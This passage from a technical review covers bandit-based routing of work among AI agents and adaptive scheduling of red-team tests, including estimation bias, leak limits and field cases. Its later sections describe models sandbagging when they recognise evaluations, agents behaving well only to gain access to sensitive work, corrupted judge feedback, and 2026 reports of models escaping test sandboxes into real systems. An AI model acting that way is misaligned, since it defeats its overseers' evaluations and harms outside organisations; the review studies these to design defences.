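| Wei and colleagues | Quality and price, no limit | Stored benchmark answers | No |
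| Qiao | Task success, with a penalty for uncertainty | Simulations; two benchmarks | No |
| Nipu and colleagues | Access to risky permissions | Simulated checks on one agent | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Disclosure beyond what the task needed | Conversations between agents, no router | Yes, with invented secrets |

*PROTEUS* (2026) presents a router that aims for a set level of service and tests it on RouterBench and SPROUT, which list how well various models answered each question and what the answers cost. *PROTEUS* combines accuracy, cost and speed into one index. The index does not measure safety, so a router with 90% of the best possible accuracy, 30% of the maximum cost and almost no delay would score about 63 out of 100 even if it sent every confidential document to an agent that leaked it.

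User satisfaction doesn't reveal leaks either. Someone who gets a good summary of a contract will probably be satisfied, even if the agent also sent the contract to another company.

A company could apply the rule of Anjarlekar and colleagues to leaks by setting Y to 1 when nothing leaked, but the rule would react slowly to such a rare event. Suppose the limit is 10 leaks in 10,000 tasks. The cheap agent from the earlier example leaks in 0.5% of tasks and the fallback in 0.05%. The router would switch to the fallback only when λ reached 0.5 / 0.0045 = 111. With a buffer of 0.0005 and the step size from the theorem, this would take about 3,650 tasks and 18 leaks, even if the router were given both rates. With the smaller steps used in the experiments, it would never switch within the 10,000 tasks. For rare and serious harms, the company needs to exclude the cheap agent before the first task.

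### Errors in labelling sensitivity

Rules that exclude agents from sensitive tasks depend on recognising those tasks. Qiao ran the closest experiment, which tested CADMAS-CTX with wrong labels on SWE-bench Lite, though the labels described whether a problem had dependencies rather than whether it was sensitive. CADMAS-CTX solved 32.8% of the problems when the labels were perfect, 31.4% when they were 85% accurate and 29.5% when they were 70% accurate. At 50% accuracy, it solved 21.8%, slightly fewer than static profiles did.

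Qiao attributes this robustness to the penalty, arguing that mislabelled tasks make an agent's results more mixed and the belief about that agent more uncertain. But this effect is small. If an agent's record changes from Beta(80, 20) to Beta(60, 40), the penalty rises only from 0.020 to 0.024. A more likely explanation is that moderate mislabelling still leaves a clear difference between the agents' average results.

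The same tolerance would be dangerous for sensitivity labels. A wrong label can send a contract to an outside provider, and the quality of the answer won't reveal the mistake, whereas tests detect the failed repair that may result from mislabeling a software problem.

Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 tasks are confidential, and the detector is 85% accurate on both confidential and ordinary tasks. It would label 75 confidential tasks as ordinary, and the router could then send them to any agent. It would also unnecessarily restrict 1,425 ordinary tasks to local agents.

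The company can make the detector more cautious. If it missed only 1% of confidential tasks but raised false alarms on 30% of ordinary ones, 5 confidential tasks would reach the wrong pool and 2,850 ordinary tasks would stay with local agents. If those agents succeed 5 percentage points less often, about 140 fewer tasks would succeed. That would be worthwhile for most companies, but training a router on quality and price alone would favor less caution, because every restriction reduces the router's reward.

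Checking the detector also takes effort. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% of confidential tasks, the company must test it on 299 correctly labelled confidential tasks and find no misses. If 5% of tasks are confidential, people would have to read about 6,000 random tasks to find 299. They cannot save time by reading only the tasks the detector marked as confidential, because the misses are among the others.

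### What routing records reveal

Even with perfect labels, the choice of agent can give away what a task was about, as *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* warns. Suppose 5% of requests are sensitive, and the router sends 95% of those and 10% of ordinary requests to a local agent. Anyone who can see the routing records can then calculate

P(sensitive | local agent) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.33

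A request sent to the local agent is therefore nearly seven times as likely to be sensitive as a request picked at random. Several such requests from one employee in a week would be stronger evidence, particularly if that employee normally uses outside agents.

A more accurate detector makes the problem worse. If the router sent only 1% of ordinary requests to the local agent, the probability would rise from 33% to 83%. The company can hide the pattern by sending more ordinary requests there. At 50%, the probability falls to 9%, but half of the ordinary work then goes to an agent that may be worse at it. Restricting access to the records has a smaller downside and should come first.

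A contextual bandit stores a description of each task along with the agent's result, and these records also need protection. A list of the agents' success rates by type of task could reveal that the company has recently handled 40 merger agreements, even if the list contains no text from them. Anjarlekar and colleagues keep separate records for each user, which would make such a list more revealing by connecting the results to individual people.

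## What the measurements mean when choices depend on earlier results

A bandit that looks for failures runs most of its tests where failures are common, so a larger share of its tests will fail than of the requests that real users send. Suppose an agent handles two categories of request (the figures are invented). Category X is 90% of its traffic and fails 1% of the time. Category Y is 10% of its traffic and fails 40% of the time. The failure rate in use is

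0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.049, or 4.9%

If the bandit gives Y 800 of 1,000 tests, it finds about 320 failures in Y and 2 in X, for a discovered rate of 32.2%. This rate depends on the test schedule as much as on the agent, which is why Zhang and colleagues warn against reading CART's failure rates as rates in deployment.

The discovered rate is also a poor measure of progress. Suppose an earlier schedule split the tests equally and found a rate of 20.5%. The team then reduces Y's failure rate from 40% to 30%, and the next schedule gives Y 80% of the tests. The discovered rate rises to 24.2%, even though the rate in use falls from 4.9% to 3.9%.

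### Reweighting by traffic

If the team knows how much traffic each category gets, it can multiply each category's observed failure rate by that share:

0.90 × 2/200 + 0.10 × 320/800 = 0.049

This recovers the true rate with little loss of precision. The 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 1,000 tests that mirror the traffic. For estimation alone, the best split would be about 650 tests for X and 350 for Y, with a margin of 0.9 points.

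The result is only as good as the traffic shares. If Y is really 20% of requests, the rate in use is 8.8%.

Reweighting also can't correct for tests that adapt within a category. CART's test-writing model uses recent results from a category to write new tests for it. Suppose the agent fails on only 5% of ordinary requests in Y but on 40% of the adapted tests, because the model has found a trick that works. The reweighted estimate is still 4.9%, but the true rate is 1.4%. The 40% doesn't measure the failure rate for ordinary users, but it is useful for judging an agent under attack, since an attacker might find the same trick.

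### Averages that come out too low

Averages from an adaptive schedule tend to be too low, even if the tests within a category never change. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three tests across two arms. Each arm gets one test, and the third goes to the arm with the higher average, or to arm A if they tie. The table shows the calculation for two categories that both have a true failure rate of 40%, with a failure counting as the reward.

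| First two tests | Probability | Third test | Expected final average, A | Expected final average, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 16% | A | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Only A fails | 24% | A | 0.70 | 0 |
| Only B fails | 24% | B | 0 | 0.70 |
| Both pass | 36% | A | 0.20 | 0 |

Weighting each possible average by its probability gives 35.2% for A and 32.8% for B. A category that starts with a failure usually gets another test, which moves its average back towards 40%, but one that starts with a pass may never be tested again, which leaves its average at zero.

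Nie and colleagues prove that every arm's average result is biased low under two conditions. Better results from an arm must never make the algorithm less likely to choose it, and when the algorithm doesn't choose an arm, that arm's results must not affect which other arm it chooses. The greedy rule, epsilon-greedy, a version of UCB and Thompson sampling meet these conditions. In simulations of Thompson sampling with five arms and 100 rounds, at least three of the five averages were too low in about two-thirds of runs.

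In testing, this bias makes categories look safer than they are, and in routing it makes agents look worse. The testing error seems more dangerous. It also persists longest for categories that the algorithm drops early, which are the ones a reader of the test report is least likely to worry about.

The category that looks worst at the end is an exception, because the team picks it for its high average. In the example, the higher of the two final averages has an expected value of 57%, although neither category's true failure rate is above 40%. A report can therefore overstate the failure rate it highlights while understating most of the others.

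### Weighting by the inverse of the choice probability

A team can correct for an adaptive schedule by recording the probability of each choice and dividing each result by the probability of collecting it. A result that had a one-in-ten chance of being collected then counts ten times. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Suppose the team has a log of 10,000 requests, 9,000 in X and 1,000 in Y, and picks 200 from X and 800 from Y at random. Each X request had a 2.2% chance of selection, so a failure in X counts as 45 failures. Each Y request had an 80% chance, so a failure in Y counts as 1.25. The estimate is

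(2 × 45 + 320 × 1.25) / 10,000 = 490 / 10,000 = 4.9%

Here the method gives the same answer as reweighting by traffic, but it also works when the probabilities change every round or differ between requests in the same category.

The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. One more failure in X would raise it by 0.45 percentage points, and there is a 13% chance that the 200 X tests find no failures, which would give an estimate of about 4.0%.

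The method also requires that choices be random and that everything the estimate covers have some chance of being selected. This rules out UCB1, because past results fully determine its next choice. The method works with Thompson sampling, but the team has to calculate each option's chance of selection, for example by repeating the draws many times, and some of those chances will be tiny. In the first example of Thompson sampling, category A had a 0.06% chance of selection, so a failure found there would count as about 1,700 failures.

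In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, the noise outweighed the benefit. With epsilon-greedy and only 8 to 40 results, the mean squared error of the weighted averages was 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain averages. Two other remedies did better:

- Held-out results. Each time the algorithm picks an arm, the team collects two results from it, one to guide later choices and one for the estimate. This removes the bias but uses only half the data for estimation. Across the short experiments, the mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than that of the plain averages.
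- Conditional likelihood. The team looks for the true averages that best explain the results, given the choices the algorithm made. This removed at least 82% of the bias and reduced the mean squared error by 1% to 60%. But the team has to know the exact selection rule and add random noise to it beforehand.

None of these methods will work on an old log if the team did not plan for them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that ecologists already use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when they search for species adaptively, and proposes that software testers develop similar corrections and evaluate them by experiment.

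### Reserving some tests for a random sample

A simpler solution is to keep some tests out of the bandit's control. The team might draw 300 of its 1,000 tests at random from recent traffic and leave the requests unchanged. The failure rate among these 300 estimates the failure rate in use without any weighting, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the team instead takes 200 from X and 100 from Y and reweights the results by traffic, the margin falls to 1.6 points.

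Random sampling finds fewer failures. In the example, 300 random tests would find about 15, while 300 under the adaptive schedule would find about 97. The random sample avoids the bias from adaptation both between and within categories, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

### Tax audits that search and estimate together

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same two goals. It audits suspicious tax returns to recover unpaid tax, and it audits a separate random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to find out whether one set of audits could do both.

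Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. Predict from 500 items of information on each return how much extra tax an audit would find.
2. Turn the predictions into scores. A setting controls how strongly the scores favour the most suspicious returns.
3. Group returns with similar scores into bins.
4. Pick a bin at random, with a higher probability for bins with higher scores, and then pick a return at random within the bin.
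5. After the audits, estimate the average for all returns by weighting each result by the inverse of its probability.

The team can also give every bin a minimum probability, which prevents very large weights.

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on random audits from 2006 to 2014 whose results were already known. Each year, the algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and learned their results a year later. The researchers repeated this on 20 random subsets of the data. In the table, bias is how far the average estimate was from the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across the subsets.

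| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from its random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from a prediction model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
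| Greedy, estimate from a prediction model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| UCB, estimate from a prediction model | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| All audits at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

With its lower-spread setting, Adaptive Bin Sampling found 3.2 times as much tax as random audits, but its spread was 1.7 times theirs. The adaptive methods all found similar amounts, and their confidence intervals overlap.

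The greedy rule found the most tax, even though it did not explore deliberately. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it explored anyway because its predictions were imperfect and the returns changed from year to year. But its estimate for all returns had a bias of 16.4%. Making about a tenth of the audits random reduced this bias to 6.1%.

Adaptive Bin Sampling is the least accurate of the four methods when bias and spread are combined into one typical error. Its estimate is off by about 25% or 31%, compared with 10% for the model-based estimate from epsilon-greedy, 15% for random audits, and 19% for the greedy rule. Henderson and colleagues still prefer it because public agencies often need an estimate that is provably unbiased. Averaging over several years would also shrink its random error, but would not remove the bias of a prediction model. A red team that doesn't need a provably unbiased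 estimate might reasonably choose epsilon-greedy.

UCB also audited more people with high incomes than the greedy rule did, without finding more tax. The model's errors were larger for these returns, and UCB could not distinguish a lack of data from greater variation in the amounts. A security team that scores failures by severity could waste tests on a highly variable category in the same way.

Applying the method to red teaming requires an existing set of cases to choose from. A tax return is the same whether or not anyone audits it, so its probability of selection is well defined. A test invented by a language model was never part of the traffic, so weighting its result cannot make it evidence about ordinary use. The method would suit a team that selects tests from logged requests, and the team could still use a separate adaptive test writer to search for new flaws.

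### Remaining risk after a clean fuzzing campaign

After a fuzzing campaign finds no bugs, researchers also want to know the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input would reveal one. The usual estimates assume that this probability would stay the same if the fuzzer found nothing new. But a coverage-guided fuzzer stores useful inputs and builds on them, so its chance of reaching a particular bug rises over time.

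*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that risk estimates designed for non-adaptive fuzzing are far too low for greybox fuzzing, which is adaptive. An engineer who relies on them might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. *STADS* (2018) found that the distortion is largest at the start of a campaign and shrinks as discoveries slow down.

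Böhme and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the next input covers new code. This is an upper limit on the residual risk, since an input that triggers an unseen bug also does something new. A natural choice is the Good–Turing estimate, which Good-UCB also uses. It divides the number of things seen exactly once by the number of runs. However, a single run can cover many new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which 1,021 pieces of code have appeared exactly once after 100 runs, so the estimate is 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so their estimate is 0.03.

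This works well for non-adaptive fuzzing. On eight programs, their median error was about a fifth of the Good–Turing error. The results for adaptive fuzzing were much worse:

| Estimate in 24-hour adaptive campaigns | Typical error | Range over eight programs |
|---|---|---|
| Older "reset" estimate | 2,600 times too low | 100 to 195,000 times too low |
| Older "mean local" estimate | 70 times too high | 13 to 740 times too high |
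| "Mean local" estimate, counting runs | 33 times too high | 2.3 to 680 times too high |

Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it can waste a lot of time. A team waiting for an estimate of one in a million might keep testing until the true probability is about one in 33 million. The method overestimates partly because it gives each stored input a 50% chance of leading to something new until the fuzzer has used it.

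A red team with 1,000 tests and no coverage map can't easily apply these methods. To bound the remaining risk in ordinary use, it has to rely mainly on its random sample.

### Agents the router did not choose

A router's records have a similar bias because the router gives different agents different tasks. Suppose a company has 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. A cheap agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a strong agent on 98% and 80%. The router sends nine in ten easy tasks to the cheap agent and nine in ten hard tasks to the strong agent.

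| Agent | Easy tasks: successes / total | Hard tasks: successes / total | Overall record | Success rate if it did every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 405 / 450 | 25 / 50 | 86% | 70% |
| Strong | 49 / 50 | 360 / 450 | 82% | 89% |

The cheap agent has the better overall record although it is worse at both kinds of task. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each agent's successes by the probability that it was assigned that kind of task. The estimated success rate is (405/0.9 + 25/0.1) / 1,000 = 70% for the cheap agent and (49/0.1 + 360/0.9) / 1,000 = 89% for the strong agent. The company needs to record everything that influenced the choice of agent. If staff redirect the most difficult requests without recording it, the recorded probabilities are wrong.

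Weighting can't be used to estimate an agent's success on tasks it is never allowed to receive, because its probability of being assigned them is zero. Suppose an outside agent has succeeded on 95% of public tasks, and 5% of the company's tasks are confidential and closed to it. Its success rate on the confidential tasks could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 90.25% to 95.25%. Data from more public tasks would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range for confidential tasks.

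A prediction model can fill the gap with an estimate, but the company would have no results to check it against. The model-based tax estimates under the greedy rule were about 16% off even though every return was eligible for an audit. For confidential work, the company can test an outside agent on invented documents in isolation. If two local agents are both allowed to see a contract, the company can also give it to both and compare the results, though this means doing the work twice.

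### Models that underperform when tested

All these corrections assume that an arm behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model may instead recognise a test and sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming in an evaluation, for example to hide a dangerous ability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which leading models sandbagged and detected that they were being evaluated.

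Suppose a model fails on 20% of ordinary requests but recognises 99% of tests and passes those. It fails only 0.2% of all tests, so it has a 55% chance of passing all 299 tests that would normally support a claim that its failure rate is below 1%. Neither weighting the results nor choosing tests at random fixes this, because the results themselves are misleading. A better check is to judge a random sample of the model's past answers to real users, since it was less likely to treat those requests as tests.

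Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, model sandbagging by making the model under test the gambler. It takes 50 tests, and each answer gets a danger score from 0 to 90. The model wants high scores, but if its total reaches a limit, the testers withdraw it. If it stays below the limit, they release it, and it can act without supervision for a further period. The model has five possible actions. The most dangerous scores 78.4 on average and the safest 2.4. Before each test, the value of continuing is

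expected reward during the remaining tests + (chance of release) × (rounds after release) × 78.4

If release is followed by 1,000 rounds, it is worth 78,400 points to the model. With a limit of 200, the model can earn less than 200 points during testing. Lowering its chance of release by one percentage point would reduce its expected score by 784 points, so hiding its ability is clearly the better strategy. In the simulations with this limit, it soon switched mainly to the safest action. With a limit of 1,000, it chose the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tests and then mixed in safer ones.

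Dyer and colleagues also propose a statistical test to distinguish a sandbagging model from an incapable one. It calculates

P(observed scores if the model can only take the safest action) / P(observed scores if the model is sandbagging optimally)

A high ratio suggests that the model is incapable, and a low one suggests sandbagging. If the descriptions of both cases are exactly right, no other test with the same error rate does better. In simulations with 10,000 score sequences of each kind, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly with a limit of 500. With a limit of 200, it became less reliable as the period after release grew longer, and with a limit of 100, it was almost useless even when that period was fairly short.

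The test becomes less useful as the safety limit gets stricter, because a strict limit forces a sandbagging model to behave almost exactly like an incapable one, so their scores barely differ. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the model from knowing how strict the limit is or how long it could act freely after release.

The test also requires knowledge that a real team would rarely have, including the score distribution for each action and what the model believes about its release. The simulated alternative covers only one kind of incapable model, and the study used no language models. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and sandbag without being detected.

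A team with access to a model's weights can also check for sandbagging by making small random changes to them. Dyer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which such changes improved the performance of some models that had been prompted or trained to sandbag. The improvement is a sign of hidden ability, since random changes would normally make a model worse.

A router can create the same incentive as a safety test. If agents must build a good record on public tasks before they may handle contracts, an agent that wants to handle contracts has a reason to behave well until it is allowed to. A longer trial period would not reveal that the agent was behaving well only to gain access.

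### Agents that overstate their ability

An agent can also gain work by overstating its abilities, on purpose or by mistake. Tomašev and colleagues argue that whoever delegates a task should match their trust to an agent's true ability, and note that current models are often overconfident even when wrong. This matters for designs such as CADMAS-CTX, which base their priors on the agents' own claims.

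The damage depends on how much weight the router gives the claim. Suppose an agent claims a 95% success rate but really succeeds 60% of the time, and the alternative is an established agent at 80%. If the router picks the agent with the higher estimated average and treats the claim as worth w past results, the new agent keeps getting work until

(0.95w + 0.60n) / (w + n) = 0.80, so n = 0.75w

where n is the number of tasks it has done. A claim worth 20 results wins it about 15 tasks, of which it fails 6. A claim worth 100 results wins it about 75 tasks, of which it fails 30.

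The router therefore corrects false claims about ordinary quality fairly quickly if it gives those claims little weight. It can't do the same for false claims about rare harms, because an agent that leaks in 1% of tasks could easily do 75 tasks without a leak. The company should probably base an agent's prior only on tests the company runs itself. It can still use an agent's claims to rule that agent out for some work, since an agent that says it can't read German contracts has little to gain from lying.

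### Corrupted feedback

A bandit can correct false claims only if its feedback is reliable, though random mistakes do limited damage. If agent A succeeds on 90% of tasks, agent B succeeds on 80%, and the judge reverses one verdict in ten at random, the recorded rates are 82% and 74%. A still ranks above B, but the router needs more tasks to detect the difference reliably.

Errors that favour one agent are more serious. If the way B writes its answers persuades the judge to pass 70% of its failures, B's recorded pass rate rises to 94%, and the router chooses B over A.

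An attacker who can change ratings needs to change very few of them, because a bandit rarely retries an arm that looks bad. Suppose the attacker marks every task done by A, the best agent, as a failure and leaves B's ratings unchanged. Under the UCB1 formula, A would get about 17 of the first 1,000 tasks and 26 of the first 10,000. The attacker could therefore divert nearly all tasks from A by falsifying about 26 of 10,000 ratings, and the company would lose nearly 1,000 successes.

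A random reserve can expose this if someone other than the usual judge rates the results. If the router sends A 100 randomly chosen tasks and an independent person checks the results, A should succeed on about 90 of them, which would be hard to reconcile with a recorded success rate of zero. Tasks with objective results, such as code that must pass a hidden test, also leave an attacker less to manipulate.

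### Evidence behind the defences

The statistical corrections have the strongest support, but their proofs assume that results are reported honestly. The defences against deceptive agents and corrupted feedback have much weaker support.

| Defence | Mathematical support | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | Unbiased if all probabilities are known and above zero | Small simulations, with much more noise than plain averages |
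| Held-out results | Unbiased | Small simulations, with slightly more error than plain averages |
| Random sample of traffic | Unbiased | Tax data, with high spread when the sample was small |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | Unbiased | Simulated choices on real tax audits |
| Counting runs to estimate remaining risk | Converges to the true value for non-adaptive testing | Eight programs; usually far too high for adaptive fuzzing |
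| Statistical test for sandbagging | Optimal if both descriptions of behaviour are exact | Simulated agents only |
| Giving little weight to an agent's own claims | The calculation above | None in the works cited here |
| Independent checks on feedback | The calculation above | None in the works cited here |

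## Field use and incident reports

Few organisations have published accounts of using bandits on live cases. Google has used one to choose fuzzing strategies, and Greece used one in 2020 to decide which travellers to test for COVID-19. Researchers at Amazon trained a bandit to route real voice assistant requests, but only by replaying logs. No user received the bandit's choices, so the researchers had to estimate how users would have responded.

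### Strategy selection in ClusterFuzz

Google uses ClusterFuzz to fuzz its own software and, through OSS-Fuzz, many open-source projects. *ClusterFuzz* (Arya and Chang, 2019), a security conference presentation by two of its developers, reports that the system was running 5,000 fuzzers on 25,000 processor cores. Each fuzzer can use several strategies, such as using only some of the stored inputs, limiting the length of new ones, or altering them with a neural network. No strategy is best for every program, so a bandit favours the combinations that have increased coverage.

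ClusterFuzz uses fixed priorities, not the bandit, to choose which programs to fuzz. It puts fuzzers that have been productive ahead of unproductive ones.

Some runs pick strategies using default weights instead of the bandit's preferences. Arya and Chang explain that these runs supply the bandit with data. This data lets it detect when a strategy it had almost dropped starts to work. If the bandit learns only from these runs, it also avoids much of the bias that arises when past results determine what data to collect next.

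The default-weight runs could also serve as a comparison group. If ClusterFuzz assigns runs to the two groups at random, Google could measure the bandit's benefit by comparing the groups' average gains in coverage. Arya and Chang don't report this comparison. They report that ClusterFuzz had found 40,000 bugs, including more than 8,500 vulnerabilities in Chrome and the open-source projects, but these totals also depend on computing power, automatic bug reports and the fuzzers that developers wrote. Google's *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz* (2019) describes eight years of development and doesn't credit any of the bugs to a bandit.

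### COVID-19 tests at the Greek border

The evidence on the Greek programme, a system called Eva, is much better. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes how Eva allocated tests at all 40 points of entry from August to the start of November 2020. In August and September, about 42,000 households a day submitted travel forms, and Greece could test about one arriving household in six. The government wanted both to find cases and to estimate how common they were, goals similar to those of the tax auditors in the study by Henderson and colleagues.

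The arms were types of traveller, defined by country and sometimes by region. Eva modelled each type's infection rate with a Beta distribution and scored a type higher when its estimated rate was high or uncertain. It used only the last 14 days of results, because infection rates changed quickly.

Eva had to allocate more than 5,000 tests each morning, and results took up to two days to arrive. A rule such as UCB1 would have kept picking the same type all day, since its scores change only when results come in. Eva therefore updated its beliefs as if each pending test had already produced an average result. For a type with an estimated infection rate r, each new test changed the belief as follows:

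Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + r, b + 1 − r)

Counting pending tests as if they had returned results at the estimated rate leaves that rate unchanged but reduces the uncertainty. For example, Beta(1, 199) has a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points. After 100 pending tests it becomes Beta(1.5, 298.5), which has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The type's score falls, so the scheduler selects other types. A red team that runs tests in parallel, or waits for people to judge them, could use the same method.

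Bastani and colleagues also adjusted the strength of Eva's beliefs so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days. They chose 500 because that is roughly the number needed to distinguish an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. Even with 500 tests, a type with a 0.5% rate has about an 8% chance of producing no positive results.

After a surge in August, Eva allocated about 40% of tests to travellers whom a greedy rule would not have picked. By Eva's own estimates, the average infection rate among the travellers tested was about 20% lower than among those the greedy rule would have chosen that day. In exchange, the exploratory tests provided recent data on traveller types whose infection rates might suddenly rise.

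### How much the Greek bandit helped

Bastani and colleagues estimated how many infected travellers other methods would have found with the same number of tests. The table shows how many infected travellers Eva found for every one that each alternative would have found.

| Alternative | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| More tests for countries with more cases per person | 1.45 | 1.09 |
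| More tests for countries with more deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| More tests for countries where more tests were positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Eva's advantage over random testing was smaller in October because fewer people travelled, so Greece could test 31% of arrivals instead of 18%. Choosing whom to test helps less when a country can test a larger share of arrivals.

The last three alternatives are a stricter comparison because they also target tests using travellers' countries of origin. Eva's advantage over them in October was about as large as the stated uncertainty, so it may have been chance. The evidence for August and September is stronger.

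No border post used random testing as a control, so the estimates rely on inverse-probability weighting. This was possible because Eva picked travellers at random within each type at each point of entry. Bastani and colleagues also had to estimate how many people of each type had arrived, because many who submitted a form never travelled.

The 20% figure compares Eva with a greedy rule one day at a time, using data that Eva's exploration had helped to collect. It does not show whether exploration improved results over the whole season. That would require estimating how the greedy rule would have performed after weeks of learning only from its own choices.

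Public statistics were a poor guide to travellers' infection risk. Bastani and colleagues trained models on cases, deaths and testing figures to identify countries whose travellers had an infection rate above 0.5%. Given one country above that rate and one below it, the models ranked them correctly 50% to 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Adding a separate adjustment for each country raised this to 62%. A security team could have a similar problem if it sets its priors from published failure rates, since its own users and tools may differ from those in the published tests.

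Officials also had to trust the system. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues wanted methods whose reasoning non-technical decision-makers could follow, as they explain in a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. Tests on apparently low-risk travellers looked wasteful until a chart with wide error bars made the reason for them clear. Thompson sampling's random draws are harder to explain, which was one argument against using it. Security teams may also face the question of why a scheduler spends part of its budget on categories that have never failed.

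### Voice-assistant routing on replayed logs

A voice assistant must choose which skill, such as a music player or a shopping service, should handle each request. Kachuee and Lee studied this problem at Amazon Alexa AI in a 2022 workshop paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Contextual Bandit Exploration*. They argue that continuous learning doesn't suit such a product because the company has to test each new routing policy thoroughly before release. Their bandit therefore learns from the current policy's logs, and they count any change from that policy as exploration.

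For each request x, they measure how closely the new policy follows the current one:

R(x) = 1 − ½ Σ |new probability − current probability|

where the sum covers all the skills that could handle the request. Suppose the current policy sends a request to skill A with a probability of 0.9 and to skill B with a probability of 0.1. If the new policy changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, then R is 1 − ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8.

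Each domain, such as shopping or music, has its own permitted range for R. A minimum of 0.95 for shopping would limit the change to 5% of the probability, which the new policy in the example would exceed. A maximum forces the new policy to behave differently, which could make sense for music.

During training, a penalty applies whenever R leaves its range:

penalty = w × max(0, minimum − R) + v × max(0, R − maximum)

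The weights w and v differ between domains, and the two training methods differ in how they set them.

The minimax method trains the policy with two opposing updates. One changes the policy to reduce the sum of lost reward and penalties, while the other raises the penalty weight on any limit the policy breaks. It is a primal-dual method, but its weights never fall, unlike the weight on harm in the earlier examples. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast the weights rise, and engineers have to tune that rate for each set of limits.

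At each step, the meta-gradient method uses the current weights to make a trial update to a copy of the policy, then checks on fresh data how badly the copy breaks the limits. It adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced those violations before updating the real policy. The weights can fall again once the policy is within its limits. The check counts every domain equally, so results from a large domain can't mask violations in a small one.

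Kachuee and Lee used about 40 million logged requests from 27 domains. The table shows how much each method reduced violations, averaged over the domains, compared with training that ignored the limits. Fixed weights stay the same throughout training.

| Limits | Fixed weights | Minimax | Meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same minimum for all domains | 64% | 63% | 76% |
| Stricter minimum for home automation, shopping and notifications | 50% | 38% | 61% |
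| As above, with forced exploration in music and knowledge | 28% | 62% | 78% |

The constraints reduced the estimated reward only slightly, from 89.5% to between 88.1% and 89.0%. The meta-gradient method reduced violations the most for all three sets of limits, without any tuning. But between 22% and 39% of the violations remained, so these limits can't replace rules that exclude a skill entirely.

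A policy that stays close to the current one can also be unsafe. If a router already sends some contracts to a careless agent, a new version that does the same gets a perfect score for R. The method suits a company that is confident in its present router and worried about sudden changes.

Kachuee and Lee estimated the reward by inverse-probability weighting, which can't cover choices that the current policy never made.

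### No published use in AI security

No developer, evaluator or company appears to have published an account of using a bandit in regular operation to schedule security tests of AI systems or to restrict sensitive work while a router learns. Some may use bandits this way without reporting it. CART comes closest among the schedulers, but its published results are experiments. The router of Liu and colleagues offers both privacy rules and Thompson sampling, but its health care example is a sample configuration, not a record of hospital use.

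The Greek programme is therefore the best field evidence for adaptive testing, but it differs from red teaming. An AI agent may recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas the virus did not respond to being tested for. The harm from a test in Greece was also small and predictable, since a traveller had to isolate for a day or two while waiting for the result. Two reports from the summer of 2026 show that tests of AI agents can do much more damage, and can harm people who are not involved in the tests.

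### Tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

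The models' task in the tests was to break into fictional companies. They were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another case, a model published harmful software that then ran on 15 real systems.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all three in late July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs. The two organisations it had reached by the time of the report had not noticed anything.

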